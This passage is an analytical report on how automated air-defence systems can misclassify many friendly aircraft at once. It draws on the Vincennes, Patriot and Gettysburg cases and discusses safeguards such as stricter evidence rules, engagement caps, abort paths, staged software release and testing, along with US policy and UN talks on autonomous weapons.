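This correlation can also help operators catch errors. If one inconsistent altitude or a call from a pilot convinces the operator that the system is faulty, the operator may reject all 100 alarms. This is more likely if someone looks for evidence about the whole system while the crew examines individual tracks. A crew that has time to check only one aircraft may still save the rest if it treats an error about that aircraft as evidence that the other alarms may also be wrong.

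Like a second sensor, a second operator may repeat the first one's mistake and so help little. This is likely if the second operator sees the same display and has heard the first call the tracks hostile. On the *Vincennes*, the captain, the adviser and the regional commander all took part in the decision, but the last two people to approve it relied on reports they had not checked.

### Whether dependable supervision is possible

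Supporters of a human check argue that every sensor and classifier can fail, and that adversaries will try to make them fail. Greitzer and Andrews (2008) call reliance on technology alone a flawed strategy for these reasons, and stress the need to improve people's awareness of what is happening around them. A person can use knowledge that designers never gave the machine, for example that an airliner often leaves a particular airport late. The crew of the *Sides* showed that people can resist a wrong label even when another ship keeps repeating it.

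The opposing argument is that checking a fast system demands too much of people. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and spent much of that time on the gunboats. He made the decision only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Hawley made a similar objection about Patriot crews.

The reviews of the *Vincennes* investigation disagreed about whether the adviser should have checked the console. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the adviser had told Rogers as fact that the aircraft was descending. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought a quick glance at the console would have shown it was climbing, and censured the adviser for not checking. Crowe recommended withdrawing the censure because it was "impossible in the heat of battle to double check every piece of data", and the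 defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, agreed. But Crowe also wrote that senior air-defence officers should confirm important reports, particularly those that change the situation just before firing.

Crowe doubted that the wrong altitude or the F-14 label had changed the outcome, since the aircraft was still unidentified, approaching the ship and not answering warnings. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. The evidence seems to favour Crist. The adviser had asked to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but Rogers waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. He might also have waited if told the aircraft was climbing.

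Ding argues that the problem began long before the crew went to sea. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, wanted its displays to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The manufacturer, RCA, did not include this, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments. Jaffe acknowledged that managers had some valid objections, including limited screen space and the risk of giving operators too much information.

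Ding also counts more than 70 references to the captain in the official investigation and none to RCA. But the investigation did recommend adding altitude to the large screens and making the IFF equipment follow the selected track automatically. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Carlucci promised changes to the displays, along with psychological testing for operators.

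The dispute arises partly because people have different kinds of check in mind. It may be reasonable to ask an operator to look at one altitude in 20 seconds, especially when it is already on the screen, but it is not reasonable to ask for a hundred classifications to be verified in that time. More time would not help if the operator has no information beyond the classifications themselves.

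## Limits for systems that act on a threat classification

Limits that designers and commanders set in advance have to provide most of the protection against a mass false positive, because operators have too little time to check many targets at once. These limits can also block justified shots, so the harm they could do in a real attack matters as much as the failure they would prevent.

### Stricter evidence before firing

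One modest limit would be to never classify a track as hostile solely because it gave no IFF reply. A silent track would stay "unknown" until there was other evidence against it. This would help most when the fault is at the receiving end, as on the *Gettysburg* in 2024, because every friendly aircraft then appears silent at once. It might not have saved the Tornado in 2003, since the computer also treated the jet's flight path as evidence of a threat.

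Looking for other evidence before acting takes time. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears 30 kilometres away arrives in 100 seconds, so a ten-second search uses a tenth of the time available. The US Navy's wartime rule for carriers avoids this delay by treating an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it shows otherwise. That rule is easier to defend for objects that fly faster than any friendly aircraft, because it then puts few friends at risk.

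A stricter limit would require two signs of hostility that no single fault or deception could produce. The Tornado's descending flight path and missing reply would not qualify, because any friendly jet that comes in to land with a broken transponder shows both. Radar signals from a missile's own seeker would be better evidence, as would a track from a different type of radar. If interference between Patriot radars created the false missile near Karbala in 2003, it would probably have failed this test.

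Suppose each sensor recognises 95% of missiles and misclassifies 1% of harmless tracks, and the sensors' errors are independent.

| Rule for firing | Missiles missed in a raid of 100 | Harmless tracks misclassified per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 5 | 100 |
| Both of two sensors | about 10 | 1 |
| Any two of three sensors | fewer than 1 | about 3 |

Requiring both sensors to agree doubles the number of missed missiles, and an attacker has to hide only one of the two signs the sensors detect. Adding a third sensor and requiring any two to agree removes most of this disadvantage, but only if no single cause can mislead two sensors.

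Using diverse classifiers gives a weaker form of the same protection, because AI models from different developers share many of their errors. Diversity can also limit how far a fault spreads. If a military divided its batteries into three equal groups and used a different classifier in each, a fault in one classifier would affect only a third of the batteries. Any of the three classifiers could have a fault, so the average number of errors would stay about the same, but the largest number of errors that one fault could cause would fall by two-thirds. The military would have to develop and test three classifiers instead of one, and an attacker could look for the weakest and strike where it was in use.

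### Limits on authority

A battery that has lost its IFF or data link has less evidence than its rules were written for. Commanders could reduce its authority until the fault is fixed, for example by switching it from automatic to semi-automatic mode. The battery that shot down the Tornado kept its full authority to fire in self-defence despite such gaps in its evidence.

This works only if somebody notices the fault, and the *Gettysburg*'s new watch did not know about its IFF trouble. A simple check would be to challenge friendly transponders at known positions, such as those on nearby ships, every few minutes. If several stopped answering at once, the crew could suspect its own equipment.

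An enemy could exploit this limit by jamming the link just before an attack. In Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, Scharre notes that unreliable communications are one reason militaries might want autonomous weapons. A compromise would allow automatic fire at objects that move in ways no aircraft can, such as a ballistic missile descending at several times the speed of sound, and require approval for everything else. This would not help against false tracks that resemble a ballistic missile, as Patriot's apparently did.

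In Hawley's account of the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, an order to ready the launchers let an automatic system shoot. If that account is right, keeping "ready" separate from "fire" would have prevented the loss. The battery could return to semi-automatic mode whenever a launcher leaves standby, so that firing takes a second order that names the target. If the second order takes five seconds, it uses about 6% of the time available to a crew with 90 seconds to stop a short-range rocket, but it would have used all the time Iron Dome's crew had in March 2018.

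Crews can also try reversible responses first. They can repeat the IFF challenge, radio a warning or send a fighter to look, just as antivirus software can quarantine a file instead of deleting it. This does little harm when the object is slow and far away, though a real attacker who receives a warning also learns that the defence has seen it. Some responses that seem harmless can still cause harm. The F-16 pilot in Iraq fired at a Patriot battery because the battery's radar had locked on to the plane, and many computers stopped working in 2010 because McAfee's program had quarantined a file they needed.

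A safe corridor needs no signal from the aircraft, so it can protect a whole formation whose transponders have failed. A corridor with a ban on firing into it might have prevented most of the losses over Sicily in 1943. It works best if crews use it only as a reason to hold fire, and don't treat everything outside it as hostile. An enemy who finds the corridor can use it too, but commanders can limit this by applying the ban only at the heights and speeds of the expected aircraft. Crews could then still fire at a ballistic missile overhead.

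### Stopping a mistake that has begun

Scharre uses the term *damage potential* for the harm an autonomous system could do between the moment it starts to fail and the moment a person corrects it. For a weapon that keeps firing at the wrong targets, this depends on:

wrong shots = rate of fire × time until somebody stops it

The battle watch captain took about five minutes to order a cease-fire over the Red Sea. In that time, a defence that fired every two seconds would take 150 wrong shots. If the order came after 20 seconds, the defence would take ten. Commanders could shorten the delay by keeping one radio channel free for cease-fire calls and letting anyone who sees a mistake use it.

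A software "kill switch" for a distant weapon works only if the communications link is up and the weapon still responds to commands. By contrast, Scharre points out that Patriot's operators in 2003 had physical access to the system and could disable it. Interceptors already in flight need their own abort signal.

An enemy who could imitate a cease-fire call could easily stop the defence from firing during a raid. Encrypting the call would make it harder to imitate. Letting it expire after 30 seconds unless somebody renewed it would limit the harm, though the missile in the earlier example would still come nine kilometres closer in that time.

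### Releasing new rules in stages

Staged release means giving a new rule or classifier to a few units first, then to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. It would have greatly reduced the damage from McAfee's signature in 2010 and CrowdStrike's update in 2024, because the faults appeared almost at once on the affected computers. Faults in air defence may take much longer to appear.

Suppose a military gives new software to a tenth of its batteries for a week. If friendly flights were as frequent as coalition flights over Iraq in 2003, and each passed one battery, about 960 would pass those batteries that week. Software that misclassifies one flight in 1,000 would have a 62% chance of making the error at least once in that time. At one in 20,500, roughly Patriot's rate of wrong engagements, the chance would be 5%.

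A better first stage is to run the new software on every battery without letting it fire. Engineers then record what it would have shot at and compare this with what was there. With ten times as many flights, the chance of seeing the rarer error in a week rises to 37%. Nobody is at risk from the new software during the trial, but people may die because of the delay if the enemy has just introduced a missile that the old software doesn't recognise.

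In Small Wars Journal, Ruzic adds that commanders need advance authority to switch off an AI model that behaves erratically and return to manual procedures. Otherwise they may spend the critical minutes finding out who can make the decision. Crews also have to practise the manual procedures, or switching off the model will leave them with no working defence.

### A cap on engagements

In May 2010 automated trading set off a "flash crash", in which the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers that halt trading if prices plunge, and Scharre suggests "human circuit breakers" for weapons. One version would let the system fire only a set number of times at tracks it classifies as hostile at the same time, then require a person's approval to continue. Pausing is riskier for an air defence than for a stock exchange, because missiles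 keep arriving during the pause.

Suppose 100 tracks turn hostile at once. With probability p they are all real missiles, and otherwise they are all friendly aircraft that one fault has made look like missiles. Let F be the harm from shooting down a friendly aircraft and M the harm from letting a missile through. If every shot hits its target and the system fires at c tracks, then:

expected harm = (1 − p)Fc + pM(100 − c)

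Each extra shot changes the expected harm by the same amount, (1 − p)F − pM. If this amount is negative, the system should fire at all 100 tracks, and if it is positive, the system should not fire at all. A cap between 0 and 100 shots therefore never gives lower expected harm than both of these options.

For example, suppose that losing an aircraft and letting a missile through each cause one unit of harm, and that p is 60%. Holding fire causes 60 units of expected harm, firing at ten tracks causes 58, and firing at all 100 causes 40. If p is 40%, the figures are 40, 42 and 60, so holding fire is best.

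An intermediate cap can be worthwhile if the first shots reveal whether the targets are real. Suppose each shot has a 20% chance of revealing this, for instance if a pilot calls on the radio or a camera shows the wreckage. The crew pauses at the cap, stops if it has learned that the targets are friendly, and otherwise fires at the rest. During the pause, 20% of any remaining missiles get through. The table keeps p at 60%.

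| Shots before the pause | Aircraft lost if all 100 are friendly | Missiles let through if all 100 are real | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fires | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| 5 | 36 | 19 | 26 |
| 15 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 26 |
| No cap | 100 | 0 | 40 |

The best cap here is 15, and anything from about 12 to 20 is nearly as good. If the cap is five, there is a one in three chance that the crew will reach the pause without knowing what it is shooting at, and if the cap is 50, the crew will almost certainly have found out long before then.

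Whether any cap is worthwhile depends mainly on the pause. Let l be the share of the remaining missiles that get through during it. If the first shots always settle the question, a cap is better than unlimited fire when:

p × l × M < (1 − p) × F

If firing on a false track does as much harm as letting a missile through, and there is a 60% chance that the raid is real, a cap does more good than harm as long as the pause lets through less than two-thirds of the remaining missiles. At a 99% chance, that limit falls to about 1%. A cap therefore suits a quiet period, when 100 sudden tracks would suggest an error, but is a bad idea once a raid is certain.

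Evidence that a target was classified correctly has to come from outside the faulty system. If a radar has mistaken a friendly jet for a missile, it will show the target disappearing when the interceptor hits, which looks like a successful interception. If a camera or another ship can identify the targets just as quickly without a shot, the crew should wait for that identification instead of testing the classification by firing on aircraft that may be friendly.

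The result also changes if harm is not proportional to the number of losses. If a single missile can sink a carrier, stopping 90 out of 100 may be hardly better than stopping none, and a cap that lets any through is useless. If losing 100 aircraft is far more than ten times as bad as losing ten, a cap may be worthwhile even when the shots provide no information.

A cap of 15 shots per battery would still let ten batteries that share a fault fire 150 times. Someone has to count shots across all the units that the fault could affect, which takes a working data link. An attacker who learned the cap could also send 15 decoys, then real missiles during the pause, so commanders would need to keep the number secret or change it often.

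A cap of 15 or more would not have prevented any of the recent losses of friendly aircraft, which involved at most three. A cap of one might have prevented the *Gettysburg*'s near miss on its second target, but it would be very dangerous in a real raid. The case for caps is much stronger for antivirus software. If McAfee's program had needed approval to quarantine the same Windows file on more than 1,000 computers, most of its customers might never have noticed the bad signature.

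### When automatic fire is the safer choice

At least 30 countries had defences with supervised automatic modes by 2015, according to Defense One, because a large, fast attack leaves people too little time to approve each shot. Suppose 40 missiles come within range of a ship over 60 seconds. An operator who takes five seconds to approve each shot can approve 12. If 80% of the interceptors hit, about 30 missiles reach the ship. A system that automatically fires at all 40 lets through eight.

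Automatic fire would have stopped 22 more missiles from hitting a ship with hundreds of people aboard, even if it also destroyed two friendly jets. In such an attack, nearly every track classified as hostile is hostile, so requiring more evidence mostly delays correct shots. Insisting on human approval for every shot in these conditions is in effect choosing to lose the ship, and possibly the aircraft that depend on it.

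The operator could approve all 40 shots with one button, which would be almost as fast. That would be a single judgement that a raid has begun, and it is worth keeping if the operator bases it on evidence the fault could not produce, such as another ship's sighting of the launches. The system could then fire automatically in one direction for a few minutes. Crews would keep the speed they need in a raid without leaving automatic mode on for weeks in skies full of friendly aircraft.

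A surprise attack may leave no time even for that. A ship close to a hostile coast may need automatic mode from the start to defend against fast, low-flying missiles. Its commanders would then do better to keep friendly aircraft out of the airspace it covers than to rely on the crew to stop a mistaken shot.

### Testing for mass failure

A test with equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft can make a dangerous system look safe, because friendly aircraft can far outnumber missiles in real operations. In such a test, 99% of the alarms from the system in the quiet-month example would be real, but only about 2% would be real at the ratio of friendly to enemy objects in Iraq in 2003.

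To show with 95% confidence that a system wrongly engages fewer than one friendly flight in 20,500, testers would need about 61,500 flights without an error. Nobody will fly that many for a test, but developers can replay recorded flights. The recordings have to be varied, because thousands of copies of the same routine landing add little evidence.

Even a million ordinary flights may not include a common trigger, so testers should also create triggers on purpose. They could load yesterday's IFF codes, cut the data link, switch on a second radar of the same type or move a safe corridor without telling one squadron. Small Wars Journal recommends tests with allied versions of enemy equipment, false sensor signals and out-of-date data. Crews should not be told which runs contain a fault, because they would then be more likely to doubt the system than they would be in war.

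Test results should include the most wrong engagements in any single run as well as the average error rate. A defence that engages all 100 friendly aircraft in five of 1,000 test runs, and none in the rest, averages 0.5 wrong engagements per run. Judged by the average alone, it would rank above a defence that makes about one isolated error per run. The figure for the worst run is more useful if testers also report what triggered the errors and how long people took to stop them.

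Ruzic wants *red teams*, which try to make a system fail, to be able to block its deployment. Program managers can currently accept the risks a red team finds and deploy the system anyway. Ruzic responds to the objection that this is too slow by arguing that a few weeks of testing take less time than the months of suspended operations that could follow a friendly-fire disaster. This argument is persuasive for a new system in peacetime, but less so for a force already under attack by a missile its software cannot recognise.

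Scharre argues that complex systems will eventually fail in ways nobody predicted, so a good test record is no reason to remove the abort path.

### How procurement contributes to accidents

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that some of these failures begin years before a weapon reaches its crew. Militaries often buy software through a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor writes the software, and its future operators can comment only during final testing, when it is too late to change the basic design. The finished system often has a confusing display, or a weakness that appears only when operators use it in ways its developers did not expect.

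Ding's example is the Patriot battery that failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in Patriot's software made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it. This was a false negative, but developers who misjudge how crews use a system could also leave a cause of false positives unfixed.

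Military accidents have two older explanations. In *normal accidents* theory, they are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, while in research on *high-reliability organisations*, experienced operators and a willingness to learn from failures can prevent them. Ding objects that researchers in both traditions begin studying military software only once it is in use. At Dhahran the problem was well understood and a fix existed, so the accident was avoidable, but a better culture within the Army alone would not have prevented it.

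Ding tests the argument on four cases. Three are accidents: the *Vincennes* in 1988, the Patriot shootdowns in 2003 and the destroyer *John S. McCain*'s collision with an oil tanker in 2017, which killed ten sailors. The fourth is the airlift from Kabul in 2021, where an Air Force software group called Kessel Run repeatedly improved its programs while people were using them. Four cases can make the theory plausible, but they are too few to measure how much procurement adds to the risk, especially since only one is a success.

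The *Gettysburg* seems to fit too, if Eyer is right that engineers delivered software with known faults and did not tell the crews. Frequent updates give developers more chances to fix mistakes, but also more chances to send a new one to every unit, as CrowdStrike did. A military that adopts faster development therefore has a greater need for staged release.

### The American directive

The main American policy is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets guidelines meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. The Department of Defense first issued it in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2023 version sets requirements but does not prohibit "the development of any particular weapon system", according to a description quoted by Breaking Defense.

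On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum also told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reversed several earlier oversight requirements.

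A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Peter Hegseth, about the danger to American and allied forces (Gallego, 2026). Gallego asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to use their own judgement, and warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm.

The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for clearer definitions within the existing policy. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met its 3 September deadline. A Senate panel also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but a panel's approval does not make them law.

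Gallego's summary of the 2023 directive lists four safeguards: weapons must work as intended, operate within a limited area, allow people to stop them, and withstand manipulation by an adversary. Allowing people to stop a weapon amounts to an abort path. The safeguard against manipulation could justify requiring a second, independent sign of hostility, but it leaves the method to developers. Limiting the area reduces the number of friendly aircraft at risk but does not cap the number of shots.

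The 2023 directive also normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships and occupied bases against saturation attacks, which is much of what Aegis and Patriot do in automatic mode. The exemption reflects the need for speed, but it covers the kind of system that has shot down friendly aircraft.

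### The United Nations talks

No treaty specifically governs autonomous weapons. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where every decision needs consensus. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, the convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted a report containing elements for a possible future agreement.

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Without that condition, a distant sensor could count as part of the weapon just because it can supply data for an attack, and might then need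 a legal review. A wider review could help prevent shared errors, since a wrong label from one sensor can mislead every battery on the network.

An earlier draft, the December 2025 text of the CCW GGE (2025), came closest to the cap on engagements. It said states should limit the types of target, duration, area and "the number of engagements" that a system can undertake autonomously. It also called for a responsible chain of command and for effects that the people in charge could anticipate and control. It did not specify how large the cap should be or whether several weapons with the same fault should share one.

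That wording may not have survived. Austria complained at a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the final report still includes human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, and a requirement that people can understand the weapon's likely effects. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that these elements create no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

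In November the convention's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the report. Many wanted to begin negotiating a binding treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient.

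Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the final night from the viewpoint of a supporter of binding rules. At about 2:00 a.m., delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been dropped. The experts will now draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

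The existing laws of war apply to these weapons, but they mainly protect civilians and others who are not fighting. They cover a mistake like the shooting down of Iran Air 655 much better than an attack on one's own jets. Even a binding treaty based on the same principles might therefore leave fratricide largely to each country's own rules.
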